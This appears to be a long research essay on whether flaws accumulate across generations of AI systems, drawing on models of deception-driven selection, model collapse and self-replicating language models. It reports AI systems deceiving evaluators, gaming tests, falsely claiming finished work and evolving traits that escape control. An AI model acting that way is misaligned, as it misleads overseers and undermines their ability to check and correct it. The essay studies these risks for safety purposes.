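Long-term success in the model depends on how good a program's descendants are, and they can be much better or worse than the program itself. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is the limit of

Z(s)^(1/s)

as s grows, provided that a limit exists. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation.

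Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. A developer who compared only the two original programs would prefer A, and after one generation A's lineage is twice as large as B's. But B's lineage overtakes A's in the third generation, and after ten it makes up 95 per cent of the two combined. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

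The average is geometric, so bad generations lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an ordinary average of 1.25, but it only doubles and halves in turn, so its exponent is 1 and it does not grow in the long run.

Harris proved that a descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent includes the success of its best branches. If all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

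One of Harris's examples shows how severe this can be. The original program has fitness 1, and each program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. Their fitness differs from the parent's by 0.5 in the first generation, 0.25 in the second, and so on. A lineage that always takes the better step approaches a fitness of 2. One that takes the worse step in the first generation can never exceed 1, even if every later step is better, so its share of the population goes to zero.

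### The locking condition

Fitness does converge to its maximum if it has an upper limit and programs can preserve the fitness they have reached. Harris calls the second condition η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose η is 10 per cent and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Programs that keep redesigning themselves lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked lines, so as a group they can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. Once a program with fitness 1.9 appears, its locked line grows by a factor of 1.9 per generation, faster than that group and every locked line with a lower fitness. The same argument works for any fitness just below 2, so average fitness approaches 2. Nearly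 all programs eventually belong to locked lines.

A weaker condition, that every program has a 10 per cent chance of a child at least as fit as itself, guarantees a long-run growth factor of at least a tenth of the maximum, here 0.2, but average fitness can still fluctuate forever. Locking also fails to ensure convergence if fitness has no upper limit, because each new record-holder can outgrow all the earlier locked lines, and most of its own children can have a fitness of zero.

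Developers could meet the locking condition by storing exact copies of each system and continuing to use the good ones, but the copies would also preserve flaws. Harris shows that if the expected value of a program to people is a continuous function of its fitness, average expected value converges to its level at maximum fitness, which need not be high. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe with no limit to its harm, expected value could fall without limit even as average fitness approached its maximum.

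### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and the other from deceiving human evaluators. Programs inherit the two traits independently, so deceptiveness does not affect how well a program designs capable successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts converge to their maximum.

Total fitness is the sum of capability, which contributes at most 10, and deception, which contributes at most 2, so it reaches 12 only when both are at their maximum. An honest program with full capability has fitness 10, so a fully deceptive rival with the same capability outgrows it by a factor of 1.2 per generation. If the two lines start out equal in size and copy themselves exactly, the honest one makes up about 1 per cent of the total after 25 generations. Because deception adds to fitness without replacing capability,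 the systems become more useful and more deceptive at the same time.

The result depends on deception increasing fitness and being independent of capability. If a program had to give up 3 units of capability to gain 2 from deception, selection would favour the honest program.

Harris provisionally recommends basing programs' reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators. Harris acknowledges that programs could still evolve ways to score well without doing what people want, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

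Harris lists several limits of the model. It has no communication, coalitions or strategic interaction between AI systems. Programs cannot adjust how they design successors in response to other programs or to people, and people do not respond to what the programs do. Designs from different lineages cannot merge, and a program cannot reuse parts of earlier systems. Real AI lineages do both, so they can recover lost abilities in ways the model leaves out.

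The model also tracks shares of the population, which can become arbitrarily small but never reach zero, so chance cannot eliminate the best program the way it does in Muller's ratchet. The model has no evaluation noise either, since each program receives exactly the resources its fitness specifies.

### Is this evolution or domestication?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think comparisons with evolution in the wild are misleading. They are responding to a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. But they think domestication "may provide a better analogue to the evolution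 of AI systems", because people control which systems reproduce.

Selection under human control can produce unselfishness. Breeders made many dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out selfish or deceitful AI systems in the same way. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would become dangerous if they "went feral" and competed to reproduce without human supervision.

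They say explicitly that "domesticated" AI should not be equated with "safe" AI. People have bred fighting dogs for aggression, so in those dogs a dangerous trait raised fitness. Domesticated crops, including varieties of potato, have turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The breeders did not understand the genetics, so they could not rule this out in advance.

The objection does not refute Harris's model, which appeared later and already gives people control over reproduction. But Boudry and Friederich raise two points that bear on the deception result. First, they argue that a system that hides its selfishness from evaluators must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Harris's result requires only an inherited tendency that makes evaluators overrate a system, not selfishness or intent.

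Their other point is that deception could increase gradually over many generations only if designers never responded effectively. The people in Harris's model never respond at all, which is a real gap. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), argues that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception probably lowers fitness.

Whether deception raises fitness depends on how often evaluators notice it. Suppose it adds 2 units of fitness when it succeeds and subtracts 10 when evaluators catch it. Deception then raises fitness on average if they catch fewer than one case in six. Even when it lowers fitness on average, the variants that evaluators catch least often lose the least, so selection also favours deception that is harder to detect. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement on an April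 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly argues that imperfect control of AI systems' reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help the systems escape it.

The three researchers also doubt that the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. Breeders selected cows for traits such as milk yield, which did not make them better at escaping control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry replies that chess computers now far surpass human players and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so being able to control one is little evidence that people can control systems that write code and help to evaluate their successors.

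Both sides agree that developers will probably be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which is the point that matters most for hidden flaws. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. But a dog breeder could watch an animal's behaviour for years before breeding from it, while an AI developer may have only a few weeks of tests to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

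## Experiments with lineages of language models

Rare failures are hard to find by testing a single model. In an experiment with a lineage, researchers know what the first model could do, so they can measure what its descendants have lost. The earliest such experiments tested what happens when models learn from each other's output.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term model collapse for the decline that occurs when each new model in a series learns from text that the previous model wrote. Rare content disappears first. Later, the models' output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

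The main cause is sampling. If a fact appears in one document in a million and the next model learns from 100,000 documents, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them contains it.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance fell when they discarded the real articles after the first generation, but only slightly when they also trained each generation on a random 10 per cent of them. Later models also produced some text that the first model would never have generated, so the lineage gained new errors and lost rare content.

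Developers seldom throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared lineages in which each generation's new data replaced the old with lineages in which it was added to the old. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories. Replacing the stories made each generation worse at predicting the original ones. When the stories accumulated, later generations did as well as the first or better.

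The accumulating dataset was also larger, so the team ran a control in which the synthetic data grew to the same size without the original stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly. Their analysis of a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, shows why. If the data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error. If they accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times what the first generation added. In the control, generation i adds about 1/i as much, so the total grows without limit.

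| Training data | Error after 10 generations (first generation = 1) | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

Even when data accumulated, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. A developer may also be unable to afford training on all the data. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size, and performance declined gradually.

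Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while another team took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that all earlier data is deleted in every generation. But they consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

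### Genetic drift in the training data

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) pointed out that model collapse resembles genetic drift, with words in place of gene variants. Riis (2026) proved in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the two are mathematically identical in a simple case. Gilestro used the same equivalence to calculate how much variety a lineage of models keeps.

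Gilestro's basic model treats knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or skills, each with a certain frequency. One generation has three steps:

1. Draw n samples from the parent's output.
2. Add m samples of verified real data, if there are any.
3. Give each item in the child the frequency it has in the combined sample.

Without real data, this is the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift. The population size is the number of training samples, n, not the number of models. A company that trains only one model per generation can therefore have very little drift of this kind if it uses many samples.

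Gilestro measures diversity as H, the probability that two items drawn at random from a model are different. Two draws from the child come from the same training sample with probability 1/n, in which case they must be identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two draws from the parent would. Each generation therefore multiplies H by 1 − 1/n on average, and after t generations

H_t = H_0 × (1 − 1/n)^t.

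Diversity halves in about 138 generations with 200 samples per generation, and in about 690,000 generations with a million. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also found that forgetting is slow in simple models if each generation has many samples.

But H mostly reflects common items, and rare ones can disappear much sooner. An item with frequency p is missing from n samples with probability (1 − p)^n. With 200 samples, an item with frequency 0.001 has an 82 per cent chance of disappearing in the first generation, while H falls by only half a per cent.

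### How much real data a lineage needs

Real data can bring lost items back, as immigrants bring lost gene variants back into a small population. Diversity then settles at a fixed share of the diversity of the real data:

m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²).

If n is much larger than m, this is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. A larger inherited sample dilutes the real data but also loses diversity more slowly, and the two effects cancel. The result therefore depends on the number of real samples, not their share.

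| Real samples per generation (m) | Share of the training data if n = 200 | Share if n = 1,000,000 | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 67% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.001% | 95% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% | 99% |

This helps explain why accumulating data worked for Gerstgrasser and colleagues. After ten generations, the original stories made up only about a tenth of the data, but their number had not changed.

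Ten real samples are far too few to protect a rare ability. The probability that m real samples include an item of frequency p is about 1 − e^(−mp). If one real example in 10,000 demonstrates a certain skill, then 10,000 examples per generation have a 63 per cent chance of including it, and raising the chance to 95 per cent requires about 30,000. Even an item that appears in one generation's real data can be lost when the next model trains on samples from that generation's model.

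Choosing the real data carefully helps preserve rare items. In one of Gilestro's simulations, which had ten topics, real data on a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, whereas the same amount spread over all ten preserved only 7 per cent. Developers can only choose data this way for abilities they know they want to keep.

Trained networks do not copy frequencies exactly, so Gilestro also tested several. Networks that generated sequences collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. This also let false items persist. A network that generated images collapsed faster, because it overrepresented whatever was already common.

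The image network learned to draw thirty kinds of handwritten digits, with each of the ten digits in three stroke thicknesses. Each new network trained only on the previous one's drawings. After fifteen generations, only one kind was left. When about 10 per cent of each generation's training data were real digits, all thirty kinds survived.

These tests confirm that real data slow or prevent collapse, but the rule about the number and share of real samples comes from the exact model. Gilestro reads an earlier result by Kazdan and colleagues as support for that rule, because the number of real samples predicted collapse better than their share did.

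Gilestro compares the irreversible part of model collapse to Muller's ratchet. In the simulations, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its new standard never recovered the lost items. But Gilestro notes that the study does not model the mutations that drive the ratchet. Items disappear by chance, whether they are useful or not, and no new harmful ones arise. The formulas therefore describe how a lineage loses items but do not predict how fast it would collect new flaws.

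They also leave out selection, although developers usually filter their training text. Riis studied filtering with simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The text eventually loses all patterns longer than the models' memory if the filter only reproduces what is already common, but longer patterns can persist indefinitely if the filter selects for quality or correctness in a way that requires them.

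Riis showed a drawback of filtering in models trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. The filter favoured text that the models could continue without running into unfamiliar word sequences, which kept them fluent for longer but made the text more repetitive. Riis claims only that later models inherit whatever text the filters let through, not that modern language models follow the same equations.

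### Merging in every generation

Recombination can stop Muller's ratchet, so merging models might similarly protect a lineage. Gilestro tested this with three lineages that started from the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage trained on 300 examples of one new skill, such as answering science questions, and 150 examples of skills it had learned earlier. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders.

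The lineages then followed different rules about merging, and Gilestro ran each rule three times.

| Rule | Accuracy on all six skills after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge with another lineage in every generation | 0.27 |

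The lineages that had to merge kept pace for three generations, reaching an accuracy of 0.65, and then fell to 0.27. Merging was useful at first, when the other lineages had skills that a model lacked. When merging was optional, it gave the lineages an early lead of 0.68 to 0.60, but the lead disappeared, and by the sixth generation every proposed merge was rejected.

Conflicting conventions caused part of the damage. If one parent has learned to answer a two-way question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", the merged model cannot do both. But these conflicts do not explain when the collapse began, because accuracy still started to fall in the fourth generation when Gilestro repeated the experiment with the conflicting skills postponed to the last two generations. The cause could be the growing number of skills or the amount of earlier training, which increased together in all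 versions of the experiment.

Merging also differs from sex in that it averages the parents' weights, whereas a child inherits an intact copy of a gene from one parent or the other. A skill that only one of three models has enters the average at a third of its strength. On difficult tasks, the average of three specialised models scored 0.41, no better than the best of the three, while a system that sent each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. On easier tasks, merged models beat all their parents, by 0.65 to 0.59 with a small base model and 0.87 to 0.81 with a larger one.

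Developers can partly predict how much accuracy models will lose when merged. Gilestro asked pairs of models the same questions and counted how often their answers differed. Pairs that disagreed more tended to lose more accuracy, whereas the distance between their weights did not predict this loss.

The lineages that never merged are the closest counterpart to asexual descent, and they did not decay. Their accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. But their training data still included real examples of their old skills, and six generations are too few to reveal a slow decline. A loss of 0.2 percentage points per generation would have added up to only 1.2 points, which would be hard to detect with the 60 questions Gilestro used to test each skill.

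### When a population marks its own work

Gilestro also simulated a population of 60 agents that evolved for 80 generations. An agent's score depended partly on how good it really was and partly on how closely it agreed with the others. The population came close to the best possible solution with this mixed score, recombination and a rule that protected diversity.

When agents were scored only on agreement, the population settled on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because selection for agreement produces agreement. The simulation is therefore little help in estimating how much outside checking is enough. It does show that a wrong consensus can look like success when judged only by the agents' scores, which are highest when they all agree.

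Removing recombination or the protection of diversity also led to worse solutions, even though outside checking ensured that the agents' true quality still counted. Gilestro did not vary the mutation rate or the method of selection, so the size of these effects could be quite different under other conditions.

### Random changes to the weights

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested something closer to the mechanism of Muller's ratchet. The experiments used very small language models in an isolated environment. In one series, each model passed on its 10,761 weights with random changes. Models that could still reproduce had more offspring if they did well at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones.

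Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The mean number of changes per copy, U, is the number of weights multiplied by the probability that a given weight changes. The share of copies with no changes is e^(−U).

| Chance of change per weight | U | Unchanged copies | Populations that died out | Models able to reproduce at the end | Average score in the game |
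|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 34% | 75 | – | 57% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 72% | 12 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 90% | none reported | 61% | 60% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% | none reported | 75% | 57% |

These values of U include harmless changes, so the number of harmful mutations per copy was lower. The last two columns cover only the populations that were still running. At the highest rate, too few were left to infer much about the rest from their ability to reproduce.

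Hintze describes the extinctions as mutational meltdown. Most changes that had any effect damaged a model's ability to reproduce, and these harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Each population had 100 places, but models that could not reproduce filled more and more of them. Drift is much stronger when only 26 of 100 models can reproduce. Half of the extinctions at the highest rate came before generation 1,327.

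Models also decayed at mutation rates that did not lead to extinction. At first, about 90 per cent of models could reproduce. At the lowest mutation rate (U = 0.03), this fell to 75 per cent, although 97 per cent of copies had no new changes. The ordinary mutation load at this rate is at most 3 per cent, so it cannot account for the whole drop. Damage must have accumulated over the generations, either by drift or by hitchhiking with changes that improved the game score.

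The game scores improved only a little. The first model handled half of the 80 trials correctly, and the average rose to between 57 and 60 per cent before stalling. The best population reached 77 per cent. Another of Hintze's lineages achieved a perfect score in 107 steps, so the game itself was not too hard. In that lineage, most variation affected only the part that played the game, so improvements seldom came with damage to reproduction.

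### Populations that stopped mutating

Twelve of the populations at the highest mutation rate survived but stopped evolving. A separate mutation arose in each and disabled the process that changed the weights, and from then on every model was an exact copy of its parent.

Exact copying spreads because none of the offspring has a new harmful mutation. At U = 1.08, only a third of ordinary copies are unchanged, so an exact copier has up to 2.9 times as many undamaged offspring as a competitor. At U = 0.03, its advantage is at most 3 per cent. This may be why populations froze only at the highest rate.

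Selection also favoured accurate copying in an earlier experiment that deliberately used models that were poor at it. The share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations. Software can reach a mutation rate of zero in a single step, whereas the drift barrier and the demands of repair keep the mutation rates of cells above zero.

Like Harris's locked lines, a frozen population can no longer decay or improve, and it keeps its existing faults. Hintze also tried to prevent freezing by not letting exact copies reproduce. All 80 populations under this rule died out, some through meltdown and others because too few models differed from their parents.

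Hintze's results show that meltdown can happen to language models as well as to organisms. But the mutations were random changes to individual numbers, and nobody intervened when a population declined. Developers who change a model deliberately, test the result and keep the old version have protections that these populations lacked. The experiments do not show how much decay would remain with those protections.

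### Content that selection ignored

Hintze also followed single lineages that carried material with no influence on their survival. One lineage carried 100 facts written as questions and answers. Selection acted on how accurately and efficiently the models copied themselves, not on whether the facts were right.

After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had changed, or about one change per thousand lines per step. At that rate, half of the lines would change within about 690 steps. The lineage could still answer 84 of the questions, because most of the changes altered only the wording of a question. For example, the first word of a question about Wimbledon became "Sporo", but the answer was still tennis. A test of the answers alone would have missed many of the changes.

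Another lineage carried a short story, which lost its title and parts of words. Two deletions shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. This was not purely neutral drift, because a shorter story took fewer resources to copy and resource use affected selection. Unused content can disappear because removing it saves resources, just as a developer might remove a rarely used ability to make a model cheaper to run.

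Selection can also destroy a population's ability to reproduce. In one population, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce too. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18. This is an extreme case of Harris's point that a program's own score can poorly predict the success of its lineage.

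The findings on facts and stories come from one lineage each, and two candidates competed at each step. They illustrate well what happens without selection, but are weak evidence about rates. The changes were also copying errors, which do not arise with stored files. A new model that has to learn the facts from its predecessor's answers might still lose some of them.

Hintze tested that kind of inheritance with Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion weights. A new model started with random weights and learned only from text the first model had generated. After training on about 2 billion word pieces, it had recovered roughly a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on seven benchmarks. It correctly answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for the parent. It learned about half of the facts the parent gave the highest probability, but only a quarter of the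 others.

This resembles the loss of rare content in model collapse, but much of the gap probably came from too little training. The parent had learned from about 36 trillion word pieces, 18,000 times as many as its offspring. The offspring's scores were still rising when training ended, and Hintze could not tell whether they would level off below the parent's. The benchmark comparison covers only one generation, so it cannot show whether such losses accumulate.

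### Deliberate changes

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) examined changes closer to redesign, in agents that save instructions for themselves and reuse them in later tasks. A mistaken instruction can affect many decisions, including ones in situations quite different from the one in which the agent wrote it.

Without safeguards, 12.4 per cent of the changes were harmful. Stricter rules for accepting a change reduced this to 6.2 per cent, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5 per cent. The tests used to accept changes agreed with later results on new tasks only about 56 per cent of the time, with or without the stricter rules. The rules therefore made the agents more cautious but no better at recognising good changes.

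The figure of 6.2 per cent is one of the few measurements of how often harmful changes get past the checks in a lineage that edits itself. If that rate applied to each of 50 successive changes, about three would be harmful. The figure excludes any flaws that the researchers' own tests did not reveal. It covers only changes to instructions that an agent writes for itself, and the rate could be very different when AI systems edit training code or choose data.

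Most of the severe losses occurred in a few lineages, while average performance improved, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss them. By testing each lineage separately, the developer could discard the damaged ones and continue from the others, as long as the tests covered the lost abilities.

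## Must flaws accumulate? The argument premise by premise

In the experiment with agents that wrote their own instructions, about one change in sixteen was harmful even under the stricter rules. Whether such changes ruin a lineage depends on what happens to them in later generations. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Each generation adds flaws that its checks miss.
2. Successors inherit these flaws.
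3. Removal does not keep pace with the new arrivals.
4. The harms add up.

Muller's ratchet operates in asexual organisms because offspring inherit mutations automatically and a line of descent almost never gets rid of one. Whether flaws are inherited or removed in an AI lineage depends on how developers work.

A common version of the argument leaves out this difference. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if compliance with safety rules falls by 1 per cent per generation, too little to detect by checking any single generation, it will have fallen by 40 per cent after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99^50 is 0.605), but applying the same loss in every generation assumes that successors inherit each loss and that nobody repairs it.

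### Flaws that get past the checks

New generations do bring flaws that their makers miss, such as OpenAI's goblins and the error in Anthropic's reward code. Checks may miss more as AI systems take over the checking. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that having each generation of AI agents do much of the research on whether the next one is safe could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent sabotages the work. Much of this research requires judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how far a laboratory test predicts behaviour in use. Training also rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers overlook.

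Current models already misreport their work. On programming tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of attempts. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Researchers can also reach a wrong conclusion by combining sound results. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared false assumption makes all ten miss it, the overall chance is about 1 per cent, a hundred million times higher.

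The premise is therefore well supported, but it doesn't specify the rate at which flaws arise. A mistake in a research report becomes a flaw in a system only if developers act on it, and nobody knows how often they do.

### Rebuilding a successor from scratch

A mutation in an animal's skin cell isn't passed to its offspring, which grow from a fertilised egg. When developers train a new base model from random numbers, the old model's weights resemble the skin cell, because the new model doesn't inherit them. The training code, data and tests are more like the egg, since the new model develops from them.

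Suppose each generation adds ten flaws to the weights and ten to the other parts, and developers remove none of them. If they train a new base model every fifth generation, the weights never contain more than 50 flaws, but the other parts contain 500 after 50 generations. Rebuilding therefore stops accumulation only in the parts that developers rebuild.

They could also recheck the data and code before each new start, but people and AI agents tend to trust work that already exists. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how this happens to agents within a single long task. For example, an agent leaves out a filter when it builds a table, and later steps treat the table as correct. When something looks wrong, the agent increasingly makes local repairs instead of rechecking its assumptions, so its results are consistent with each other but still false. A research project that passes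 from one model to the next could go wrong in the same way, because the new model starts with the old one's files.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and the new model may lack good habits that the old one had but nobody wrote down.

### Stored versions and rollback

Muller's ratchet depends on the permanent loss of the least-loaded class. A developer who keeps every version can't lose the best system this way, because its file still exists after everyone has stopped using it. Some self-editing agents keep such an archive automatically, and *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes examples.

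Restoring an earlier version means giving up later gains. If a lineage improves by 2 per cent per generation and developers discover a flaw that is fifteen generations old, returning to the last version without the flaw would reduce current performance by about 26 per cent, so they may well decide to keep the flawed version.

They can avoid the loss if they can remove only the flaw. Programmers can often undo a single edit and keep everything that came after it. This has the same effect as recombination, because it joins the intact old part to the improved new ones. OpenAI dealt with the goblins similarly, by removing the reward signal and filtering the data. A flaw in the weights is harder to isolate because training spreads what a model learns across many numbers, each of which also serves other purposes.

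Someone must also know which version is clean. With a good test for the flaw, a developer with 64 stored versions can find the first flawed one in six tests. The developer tests the middle version to see which half contains the first flawed one, then tests the middle of that half, and so on. Even for a flaw that shows up once in 100,000 answers, the six tests need about 1.8 million answers in all, which is feasible for a company that runs the model at scale.

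The archive is of little use without a test for the flaw. Even the oldest version isn't a safe choice, because it keeps its original flaws, some of which later versions may have lost. The locked lines in Harris's model and Hintze's frozen populations keep their original flaws in the same way.

### Who finds the old flaws?

A flaw may become easier to find as it is passed down, because each generation of AI systems is better at research than the one before. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI systems can reduce known kinds of misbehaviour by retraining other models. They try methods and keep those that improve a benchmark, so this approach doesn't work for flaws that no benchmark measures.

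Some failures have no benchmark because they are new. Others have none because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, though they could become dangerous in a more capable successor. The paper suggests training a model to predict such failures from the known failures of earlier generations. This is still a proposal, but it would let developers use a lineage's past failures to repair later models, whereas no biological lineage can use its history for repair.

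Repeated inspection helps less if the inspectors share blind spots. Three independent inspectors who each find 40 per cent of flaws would together miss 22 per cent. If all three find the same 40 per cent, they miss 60 per cent.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested how well language models find defects in translations of mathematics into a form that computers can check. On average, three attempts by the same model left 64 per cent of the defects unidentified. One of the best models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms. Taking its best attempt at each item raised the score only to 52.6 per cent. The attempts must have been fairly similar, although the figures don't show whether they shared blind spots or the defects were hard to find.

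The obvious remedy is to use different inspectors. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests trying a varied population of AI researchers that "are likely to break in slightly different ways", so that they can notice and repair each other's faults. It doesn't claim that this would work. Different models may also be less varied than they look. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be more alike than errors in human research, because AI agents share weights, data and training methods.

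Old versions are another source of variety. A model that predates a flaw has not inherited it and can examine its successors' output. But it is also less capable, so it may not understand what it is checking.

### A model of flaws and repairs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of removal. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and its numbers are not measurements. Let L(t) be the number of flaws in generation t, u the number of new flaws per generation that the checks miss, and r the share of existing flaws that developers remove in each generation. Then

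L(t + 1) = (1 − r) × L(t) + u.

The number of flaws stops changing when developers remove as many as they add, so that rL = u. It therefore settles at

u/r.

With 20 new flaws per generation and a lineage that starts with none:

| Share removed per generation (r) | Flaws after 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 183 | 636 | 1,000 |
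| None | 200 | 1,000 | No limit |

The equation has the same form as the one for harmful mutations in a very large population, with r in place of the selection coefficient s. Any constant rate of removal above zero keeps the number of flaws from growing endlessly. Removal can start out slower than the arrival of new flaws, because the number removed rises as flaws build up.

A low removal rate helps little in the short run. Removing 2 per cent of flaws per generation eliminates only 17 of the first 200, leaving 183. But the rate can change. If a much better inspector arrives after ten generations and removes half of all flaws per generation, the total falls to about 111 in one generation and eventually to 40.

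Removal could also become less effective as flaws mount, because people have limited time or because the flaws affect the systems that do the checking. Suppose that

r = r0 / (1 + L/K),

where r0 is the share removed when there are few flaws and K is the number of flaws at which that share has halved. Developers then remove r0 × L/(1 + L/K) flaws per generation. This number rises with L but always stays below r0 × K. If u is lower than that limit, the flaws settle at

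u / (r0 − u/K).

If u, the number of new flaws per generation, is at or above the limit, flaws increase forever. With r0 = 0.2 and K = 500, the limit is 100 new flaws per generation.

| New flaws per generation (u) | Long-run number if r stays at 20% | Long-run number if removal weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 125 |
| 50 | 250 | 500 |
| 80 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 95 | 475 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 500 | No limit |

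The weakening hardly matters far below the limit, but a small increase in new flaws has a very large effect near it, so a company there that speeds up its research without adding checks could move from a stable state to an unstable one.

In both versions, all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that one of the 20 new flaws in each generation is invisible to every inspector in the lineage, while developers remove 20 per cent of the others. The visible flaws settle at 95, but the invisible ones grow by one per generation and outnumber them after 95 generations. Developers who calculated an average removal rate from known flaws would miss this growth.

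Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) observed something like the levelling-off in *SAHOO*. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, revise its own answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds, and measured how far the answers drifted in meaning, wording, structure and statistical make-up. Average drift rose, then levelled off after three to five rounds.

This is weak support for a steady state in real lineages. The model revised answers rather than building a successor, and drift still tended upward in 68 of the tasks. The rules also called for stopping any task whose drift passed a threshold, which may have kept the average down. The paper gives contradictory figures for how many tasks converged, with 27.5 per cent in one place and about 91 per cent in others.

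### When harms add up

Flaws can grow in number without doing more harm, because several may spoil the same answers. Twenty flaws that each spoil 1 per cent of answers spoil 20 per cent in total if they all affect different answers, but only 1 per cent if they all affect the same rare requests.

Some changes also cancel out. If a model randomly becomes one unit more or less talkative in each generation, it will typically be about 10 units from its starting point after 100 generations, compared with 100 units if every change goes in the same direction. Direction therefore matters more than step size, and selection can supply a direction. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* cites evidence that safety training makes models worse at reasoning. Developers who select for performance would then favour variants that have lost some of that training.

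Harm can also grow faster than the number of flaws. Suppose a system has three independent safeguards that each stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. One request in a million gets past all three. If a flaw disables one safeguard, one in 10,000 gets through, and if a second fails, one in 100 does. A test with 1,000 dangerous requests would probably miss the first failure, even though harm had risen a hundredfold. In biology, mutations that do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects can slow the ratchet, but developers get that benefit only if their tests detect the damage before the last safeguard fails.

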